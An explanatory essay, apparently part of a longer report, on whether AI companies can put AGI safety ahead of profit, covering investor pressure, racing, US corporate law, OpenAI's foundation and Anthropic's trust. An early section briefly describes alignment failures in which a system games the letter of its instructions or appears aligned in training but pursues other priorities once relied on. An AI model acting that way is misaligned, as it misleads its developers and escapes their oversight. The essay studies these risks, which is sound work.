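# Can AI companies put AGI safety ahead of profit? Investor pressure, racing and "burning timeline"

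## The question and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and some of the people who run them say it could end in catastrophe. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appeared in its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

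*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the research literature, defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but humanity could eventually recover, and as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Harm on either scale would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the company responsible. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Nolan reported that Anthropic conceded in the same filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

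Managers who take such warnings seriously may have to choose between a safer course and a more profitable one. Many critics doubt that they could choose safety even if they wanted to, because investors expect returns and rivals will not wait. That doubt can be stated as an argument with three premises, each of which could be true, false or true only of some companies.

### Alignment and restraint

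A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. Developers produce one in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the program to fit huge amounts of data or to score well on set tasks.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Stopping criminals from misusing a system that works as designed is a separate problem. Grey and Segerie describe several ways alignment can fail. A system may score well by following the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. It may also appear aligned during training but show other priorities once people rely on it.

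Human error can have similar results. While training GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI's researchers accidentally flipped a plus sign to a minus in the function that scored the model's output. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to make its text as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished. Nobody was harmed, but the same mistake with a far more capable system might have worse consequences.

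Restraint means giving up or delaying a training run, a release or a capability that would have been profitable, in order to lower risk. The word "profitable" matters here. If a software company stops its coding assistant from deleting customers' files, it has made the product safer and easier to sell, and has given up nothing. Restraint starts where that overlap ends, and it usually takes one of these forms:

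- Withholding a model. The company finishes a model and then does not release it, or releases it only to selected users. By then it has already paid for the training, so it loses the revenue that was supposed to recover the cost. OpenAI has a formal mechanism for this. Its nonprofit parent can veto new releases under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.
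- Delaying training. The company postpones its next model until its safety methods have caught up. The main cost is time, and outsiders may never learn that the company paid it, since there is no finished model to point to.
- Spending computing power on monitoring. The company uses some of its processors to check what its models are doing, when those processors could have served customers or trained the next model. People cannot do all of this checking themselves. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the pace of its models' autonomous work could outrun human reviewers, as reported by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Computing power is also expensive: Mills put the company's commitments to buy it at $750 billion.

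### The companies

Five developers appear throughout. They differ a good deal in who owns them and in how much of their income depends on AI.

- OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models. When it reorganized in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation held 26% of the company and the right to appoint its whole board, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, AP (2026) reported.
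- Anthropic sells access to Claude, and its shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, as set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and belongs to Google's publicly traded parent, Alphabet. Google builds the laboratory's Gemini models into its search engine and other products, and sells businesses access to them.
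- Meta, also publicly traded, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns most of its money from advertising. It builds AI models largely for use in those services. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes.
- SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, merged in early 2026 with xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX went public in June, and Musk holds 84% of the votes, by the count of the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*. AI now brings in more than half of its revenue, as Rogers (2026), in *SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, reported.

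The term "investors" therefore covers quite different people. At Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, founders can outvote everyone else on most questions, and outside shareholders who dislike a decision can do little except sell their shares. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

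### The argument against relying on voluntary restraint

The main argument runs as follows.

1. Some measures that lower the risk from AGI mean giving up valuable capabilities or time.
2. Owners and investors can make managers refuse such measures.
3. A company that took them anyway would fall behind rivals that did not, and the risk would remain.

Therefore the public cannot rely on voluntary restraint, and only rules that bind all rivals will do.

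People were making versions of this argument well before any of the AI start-ups went public. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote that developers who slowed down on ethical grounds "would give more unscrupulous developers an advantage". They thought even companies that wanted to take more care would probably give in to competitive pressure.

Hendrycks and colleagues use OpenAI and Anthropic as their example. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to work without needing a financial return. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which set out to concentrate on safety research but came to accept what they quote as the "necessity of commercialization".

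Premise 1 is a claim about technology and money, and it holds only if the safer course is sometimes less profitable. If every safety measure paid for itself, managers would adopt them all and investors would approve. Anthropic described one case of conflict to its shareholders. In the passage that Mills quotes, it wrote that its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. A company in that position could keep its safety measures in step with its models only by holding capabilities back. The next section, *When safety costs money, and what owners and the law then ask of managers*, covers how much safety measures cost and who bears the cost.

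Premise 2 is about power inside a company. Shareholders elect directors, and directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Investors can also decline to provide the next round of funding, which is a serious threat to a business that spends on computing power years before it earns the money back. This pressure can block a safety measure even if nobody forbids it, because a manager who expects a fight may never propose it. Grey and Segerie add that the quarterly pressure on public companies to show progress leaves little room for safety work that needs months or years.

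The premise is only that owners can prevail over managers, not that they always do. The later section on money and the law covers whether managers are legally obliged to give way. *Boards, trusts and foundations meant to outrank investors* covers the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic have made so that managers don't have to give way.

Premise 3 concerns rivals and contains two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The first is that a company that holds back falls behind its rivals. In Grey and Segerie's account, one company trims its safety testing to release sooner. This improves its expected market position and worsens its competitors' positions, so they trim their own testing to catch up. They all end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but each spends less on safety than it would have liked. This is a collective action problem because all would gain if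 all held back, but each has reason not to do so alone.

Many people inside the industry accept this description, including the 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) similarly interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

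Premise 3 also claims that the risk would remain if one company held back. If several companies are close to building the same dangerous system, one company's withdrawal changes who builds it first, and perhaps by how many months, but another company still builds it. This does not follow from the first claim, because a company might lose a great deal of business by holding back and still make the world safer, for instance if its rivals were far behind or depended on copying its results. *Whether competition punishes the company that holds back* covers both claims. *What companies have done when safety had a price* then checks all three premises against the record, since together they predict that costly restraint will be rare and short-lived.

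The conclusion also has two parts, that voluntary restraint is unreliable and that binding rules are the only remedy. The first part alone does not establish the second. Grey and Segerie supply part of the missing argument by claiming that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards unless an outsider can enforce the promise. Its managers may mean what they say and still cut corners once a competitor pulls ahead.

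They contrast AI with the drug industry, where companies also compete hard and hurry to market. Regulators there require extensive testing before any sale, and a company that skimps on testing faces rejection, lawsuits and a ruined reputation. A cautious firm therefore loses little to a careless one, because the careless one cannot sell its product. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommended safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

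Two other remedies have to be ruled out first, and each addresses a different premise. A board or trust that outranks investors addresses premise 2. It would let managers choose a costly safety measure, but it would not make rivals do the same. A conditional commitment, which is a promise that takes effect only if rivals meet a stated condition, addresses premise 3. A company can offer to slow down if the others do, and so avoid slowing down alone. *Promises that depend on what rivals do* examines whether such offers can work without a government behind them. *Laws and government agreements that cover every developer* examines the remedy that the argument supports, including whether governments, which also compete with one another, can agree on binding rules and enforce them.

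### The charge of burning timeline

A second charge against the developers is that even a harmless product may attract money, talent and imitators to the field, so that someone builds a dangerous system sooner and there is less time to prepare.

Critics say a company is "burning timeline" when its advances shorten the time left before AGI. *What "burning timeline" means* covers how one company's advance might do this and whether anyone can measure the effect. Developers mainly reply that a company that moves fast now can gain a lead over its rivals and use it for safety work later, when that work matters most. *The case for moving fast now and slowing down later* covers this reply.

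## When safety costs money, and what owners and the law then ask of managers

Much safety work pays for itself. It makes a product easier to sell and can spare the developer lawsuits from people its chatbot has harmed, so investors have no reason to object.

How much safety work pays for itself depends partly on what rivals sell. Refusals that reassure business customers this year could lose sales next year if rivals' models answer the same requests. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models once answered almost any question, even a dangerous one, but have since become much more cautious. She wondered whether the companies would rethink those guardrails as competition grows from Chinese models that will probably tell users whatever they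 want.

Other measures cost money without threatening the business. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic can afford them. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion of profit. A safety program that cost 1% of revenue would take about a tenth of that profit. The unadjusted figures are less favorable. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue over the first nine months of the year.

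Premise 1 is about larger measures, such as OpenAI's pause in training in 2026. During a long delay, a company loses sales but must still pay for computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. The commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much higher sales. It could easily survive a delay of a few weeks, but if it stopped improving its models for a year or two, it might struggle to pay for what it has ordered. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would limit the speed of its frontier development only if the whole industry did, and that it plays down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety".

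### A launch that pays its owners and harms everyone else

A decision can be good for a company's owners and terrible for everyone else. In an invented example, a company worth $1 trillion has finished a new model. Launching it would earn $100 billion but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys $100 trillion of value, including the entire company.

The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. For the company's shareholders, that is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the launch leaves them $90 billion ahead on average. For society, it is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. Even after counting the company's $100 billion gain, society loses $900 billion on average.

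More caution looks just as unattractive to the company. Suppose three more months of testing would halve the chance of disaster but cost $20 billion in lost sales. The delay would reduce society's expected loss by $500 billion but shareholders' by only $5 billion, leaving shareholders $15 billion worse off.

The threat of lawsuits doesn't close this gap. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Insurance could pay some of the rest, but Anthropic has conceded that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

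The shareholders also couldn't take the profit and make up for the harm afterwards. The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should pursue only profit, which leaves owners free to do good with their own money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied that this fails when nobody can separate the harm from the activity that causes it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, illustrates their reply with coal, since leaving it unburned is more efficient than removing the pollution from the air later. An AI catastrophe would be much harder to make up for, because there might be nobody left to compensate. In the example, shareholders who gave away the whole $100 billion would cover a tenth of society's expected loss.

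Anthropic's charitable pledges could do a great deal of good, but they also would not make a dangerous launch safer. Ortutay reported that the company has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth.

### Investors who own a slice of everything

Most large investors own shares in many companies, so the calculation is different for them. Suppose that $50 trillion of the $100 trillion at stake is the value of publicly listed companies, and that a fund owns 1% of every one of them. The fund's share of the profit from the launch is $1 billion. With a 1% chance of losing the $50 trillion, its share of the expected loss is $5 billion. If the fund had a vote on the launch, it should vote no.

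| Who is deciding | Gain from the launch | Expected loss | Result | Highest chance of disaster at which the launch still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who own only this company | $100bn | $10bn | $90bn ahead | 10% |
| Fund with 1% of all listed companies | $1bn | $5bn | $4bn behind | 0.2% |
| Society | $100bn | $1tn | $900bn behind | 0.1% |

According to the last column, shareholders with all their money in the company should accept any risk of disaster up to one in ten. The fund should refuse any risk above one in 500, which is close to society's limit. In practice the fund should be even more cautious, because part of the $100 billion would come from sales lost by rivals it also owns.

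This is a real objection to premise 2, which assumes investors always want the profitable option. But such an investor would rarely get to cast that vote, because directors and managers decide when to launch a model. Shareholders mostly elect directors and vote on mergers and the occasional proposal. Many diversified funds also track an index, hold thousands of companies and employ few people to study each one. The founders would outvote them anyway at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX.

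The funds may also doubt the risk. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 would back the launch in the example. Investors bought Anthropic's shares at a valuation above $1 trillion shortly after the company warned them of existential risk. Some presumably did not believe the warning. Others may have believed it but reasoned that buying shares would not change the danger.

Diversification can also make investors keener on speed, because an owner of the whole market gains if AI makes other companies more productive. If the launch raised the value of those companies by $400 billion, that would cancel the fund's expected loss, and the fund would have no financial reason to object.

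### What US law asks of directors

American law gives company directors a lot of freedom, within limits, to make decisions that don't maximize profit, though people often say it forces them to.

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Directors of a Delaware company have a duty of care, to inform themselves properly before making decisions, and a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for personal gain. For ordinary companies, Delaware's courts broadly accept shareholder primacy, the view that managers should serve shareholders' interests first. But they do not require directors to prove that each decision was the most profitable one available.

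The business judgment rule gives directors this freedom. Under it, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. An Illinois appeals court applied the same idea in Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), where a Chicago Cubs shareholder complained that the team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, would not install lights for night games. According to the complaint, Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about how night games would affect the neighborhood. The court threw the case out, reasoning that a declining neighborhood could hurt the team as well. A board that delayed an AI model could argue that a disaster might destroy the company, which is a much better business reason than Wrigley's.

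People who argue that managers have a duty to maximize profit usually cite Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, which Michigan's Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the company, stopped paying special dividends despite its huge surplus because he wanted to expand production and cut the price of cars. He also spoke of spreading the benefits to workers and the public. The Dodge brothers, who held 10% and had started a rival carmaker, sued. The court held that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the expansion and left Ford free to run the business as he saw fit, on the ground that judges are not business experts.

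Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in business disputes, came closest to making directors pursue profit in eBay v. Newmark (2010). EBay owned about 28% of Craigslist, a classified advertising website. Craig Newmark, its founder, and Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive, owned the rest and ran it largely as a free community service. When eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", which would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They argued that this would protect Craigslist's culture after their deaths. The court struck down the pill, holding that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend a policy that openly aims not to maximize the company's value for its stockholders. But it did not order Craigslist to charge for its free advertisements.

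In both cases a controlling owner had put minority shareholders at a disadvantage and justified it on grounds other than those shareholders' interests. The practical lesson is that directors of an ordinary company can delay a model because an accident would ruin the company's reputation, but they run a legal risk if they declare that the delay will leave shareholders permanently poorer and that they are doing it for the sake of outsiders. The US Supreme Court observed in Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014) that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else".

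Directors of an ordinary company cannot rely on the argument about diversified owners. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a Meta shareholder with a broad portfolio argued that Meta's directors should have considered the damage that the company's pursuit of profit did to his other investments. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. In the invented example, the law directs the board to the top row of the table.

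Courts are strictest when a company is up for sale. Under Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision, directors who have decided to sell control must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He said Musk offered so much more than the advisers' valuation that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police the public square.

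That slightly overstates the duty. If a board has not put its company up for sale, Delaware's courts let it reject a high offer when it believes, in good faith and after proper inquiry, that its own plans are worth more. Twitter's directors would have struggled to argue that their plans were worth more than Musk's offer if their advisers disagreed, and distrust of Musk would not have been a sufficient reason to refuse.

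### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. They must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted that benefit.

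The PBC form lets directors say openly that a decision will cost shareholders money and that they made it for the public's sake, a position Newmark and Buckmaster could not defend. Directors can also weigh the public benefit when someone offers to buy the company. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered how Musk's ownership would affect public debate.

The form does much less to make directors choose safety. Under the statute, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if it was informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some scholars doubt such a deferential standard could hold directors accountable if they betrayed the public interest. Some of those scholars consider the form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary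 companies who consider outsiders' interests.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the people an unsafe model might hurt cannot. Directors owe those people no duty merely because the charter mentions the public benefit. In a listed PBC, the shareholders who sue must together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, the $2 million threshold would apply, and many investors could meet it, but most shareholders have little reason to challenge a dangerous but profitable decision. A campaign group could buy enough shares to sue over safety, but it would then have to show that no sensible person could have approved the decision.

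There are also few publicly traded PBCs to learn from. Ortutay's examples are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all of which are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Kreps told her that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic stated the balancing duty on the cover of its prospectus. It also disclosed there that its founders hold a majority of the vote through a single share with no claim on profits. Investors who bought on those terms would find it hard to complain later that they weren't told profit might come second.

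Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it, as Ortutay notes. Anthropic's commitment is backed by a statute, but the experts Ortutay interviewed thought the company had kept wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Profit is easier to measure. Kreps added that people immersed in Silicon Valley, where many are convinced their work is good for humanity, might not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

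Anthropic did give investors a concrete example of how acting on principle could cost money. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned the resulting dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases. Holding back the next model would affect every customer, whereas this refusal restricted how one customer could use existing models.

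Most of the disclosures concern shareholders' own losses, because securities law requires a company to disclose what could cost its investors money. Harm to outsiders comes in mainly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. In the invented example, a prospectus would have to cover the $10 billion but could largely pass over the $1 trillion. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company had written little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public.

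Amodei went further at the listing on November 19. He said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, spending "as long as is necessary" to be sure of their safety, and promised not to give in to business or political pressure, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This sounds firmer than the industry-wide condition that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. The two are consistent if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would finish its own safety checks before each release, and would slow its general progress only alongside others. In either case, Anthropic's managers decide when they are confident enough, and no shareholder or regulator can use that speech to hold them to a particular standard.

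### Pressure that needs no legal duty

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes Hart and Zingales, who argue that boards choose the profitable option partly because they wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value. That belief can stop a board from delaying a model as effectively as a real duty would. A good lawyer could correct it, but the financial pressures are harder to remove.

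Capital is the most obvious of these. Lévesque doubts that companies that depend on raising capital have the right incentives to put humanity's benefit first when doing so would hurt their finances. The listing eased the problem for Anthropic, at least for a while. NPR reported that the company raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares. Amodei argued that the stronger finances only strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing. He has a point, because a company with plenty of cash can get through a few quarters of disappointing investors. That is harder if it must sell more shares to pay for computing power, because a lower share price means giving up more of the company to raise the same amount.

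Managers and staff also lose money themselves when the share price falls, because they own shares. Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to a Reuters story republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), but NPR put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion, over a thousand times as much. NPR also estimated that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 10%, an employee with the average holding would lose more than $4 million on paper. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how staff approach safety decisions.

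Unlike the diversified fund, these people have most of their wealth in one company, so their finances put them in the top row of the table, where a 10% chance of disaster is acceptable. But they would also suffer the disaster themselves, and many joined Anthropic because they worry about one. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth also weakens their personal financial motive, although the causes they support would then benefit from a higher share price.

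*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and partners who hold a large claim on a company's future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace. The chapter predicts that these groups will pull OpenAI and Anthropic toward profit, even though both companies have reduced the power of their ordinary shareholders. Its main evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, which was both a major investor and a supplier of computing power. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

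The episode shows that staff and investors can overturn a board's decision without the legal right to do so. It is weaker evidence that they will overturn a safety decision, because people still dispute why the board dismissed Altman. The board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it, and an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. Staff can also press for safety. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, could threaten to leave a company they thought reckless.

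The possibility of a takeover puts pressure on directors even if nobody makes a bid. Hart and Zingales imagine a bidder who plans to raise a company's profits by making it "dirty", for instance by dropping costly safeguards. Suppose the shares trade at $100 and the bidder offers $110. A small shareholder who dislikes the plan knows that her 1,000 shares won't decide the outcome, so she may as well sell and take the extra $10,000. If enough shareholders reason like this, the bidder wins. Directors who expect this may drop the safeguards themselves to keep the share price up and keep their jobs. Directors don't face this pressure at a company whose founders control the vote, since a bidder can't win without them. A hostile takeover is therefore a much smaller worry for Anthropic than the cost of computing power or the wealth of its staff.

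Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and judges that all three, despite their different legal forms, resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. If so, legal form matters less than financial interest. But three companies are a small sample, and they compete with one another, so competition may explain some of the behavior that Lévesque attributes to financial interest.

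## Boards, trusts and foundations meant to outrank investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have each let a body without shareholders choose most of the company's directors. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, so whoever picks them can in principle stop a dangerous launch even if every investor wants it. If that works in practice, premise 2 is false at those two companies.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can directly stop a release | Who could undo the arrangement |
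|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | The nonprofit's directors, who also chose their own successors | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, under the eye of two state attorneys general |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | A safety committee of the foundation | The foundation's board, after notice to the attorneys general |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote for the other three | The company's board and managers, but not the trust | The founders and employees together |
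| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet | No separate body exists |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Zuckerberg | No separate body exists |

### OpenAI's nonprofit board and capped returns

OpenAI began as a charity, so it had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization, and investors got a claim on profits but no vote on who ran it. Investors also couldn't easily challenge the board in court. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that usually only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

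OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. Microsoft and others agreed to a cap of up to 100 times their investment, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. Commercial licenses for AGI were to benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not investors, and OpenAI advised people to think of an investment as close to a donation.

The cap on investors' returns would have mattered most if AGI had turned out to be extremely profitable. Investors who had reached their limit would have gained nothing from another risky launch. The cap had very little effect on investors below the limit. Someone who had made ten times their money still wanted the next product as much as an ordinary shareholder did.

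### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They didn't need anyone else's approval. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company but could not vote on the decision or replace the directors.

The board kept its full legal power over the next few days, but it could not run the company without staff or computers. Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Nearly all of the roughly 770 threatened to accept, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that cutting it off would effectively paralyze the company's work.

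The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that after the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing their stakes at zero. The sale closed in February 2024, after Altman had returned.

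Nobody knows how much of the revolt was about money. Many employees admired Altman, and the board gave them almost no explanation for firing him. But because of the share sale, even employees with doubts about Altman stood to lose a lot of money by siding with the board.

The directors could have refused to back down. One of them, Helen Toner, argued during the crisis that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of the charity's duties, but a collapse might not have made anyone safer. Most of OpenAI's researchers would have gone to Microsoft, which no nonprofit controlled, and could have resumed much the same work there.

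The episode is the clearest evidence so far that a board can have all the formal power it needs and still lose. It is less clear whether the dispute was about safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Those complaints are relevant to safety, because a board can't stop a launch it doesn't know about, but the directors were not trying to block a particular model.

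### The foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI later concluded that donations and investments with capped profits could not fund AGI. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials have a duty to protect charitable assets, which gave them more leverage than any investor or campaigner.

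OpenAI's October 2025 conversion replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the PBC's directors. These rights come from a special class of shares, so selling more stock to the public does not weaken them.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached conditions to her decision not to object, and California's, Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement with the company. The most important ones work like this:

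- On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the PBC's. The chair may attend the PBC's board meetings as an observer.
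- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stricter than the ordinary PBC duty to balance several interests. In the hypothetical $100 billion launch, OpenAI's directors could not consider the $100 billion at all. The conditions also give a public official grounds to complain if directors ignore them.

The arrangement also has weak points. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board at the time of the conversion. If the foundation had to decide whether to overrule a launch that the PBC's board wanted, nearly the same people would make both decisions. The attorneys general partly addressed this by requiring the foundation to have, within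 a year, at least two directors who served only on its board.

The foundation is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. A decision that cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion would make the foundation's 26% stake worth $26 billion less, leaving it with less to give away. It will also receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Under the old structure, the nonprofit stood to gain only after investors had reached their caps, but the foundation now gains from any increase in OpenAI's value, as other investors do.

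Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI's nonprofit who now owns a rival, sued in 2024 to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He argued that Altman and others had betrayed a charitable trust. In March 2025 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the conversion while the case went ahead. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and she accepted its finding.

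The case therefore left the new structure in place without resolving whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified in the case that he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. His testimony supports the board's public explanation that it had lost trust in Altman, and gives little support to the theory that it dismissed him to stop a dangerous model.

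### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI about three years before that crisis and set up their company differently. It has always been for-profit, and a separate trust elects most of its board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, explained that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. The public benefit corporation (PBC) form allows directors to weigh the public's interests but gives them no incentive to do so. Anthropic meant the trust to supply that incentive by creating what it called a different kind of stockholder.

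The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and since then trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust's single Class T share pays nothing but lets it elect and remove certain directors, "who together will constitute a majority" of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

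The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust grew in stages. The trust was originally due to elect three of five directors by May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who advised the company, describes the gradual handover. Anthropic said it delayed the handover because a young company works best with few people to consult and affects outsiders more as it grows.

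If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not veto the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise the directors to delay the release and, if the directors refused, replace the four directors they control. The four new directors could then outvote the other three and replace the chief executive if necessary.

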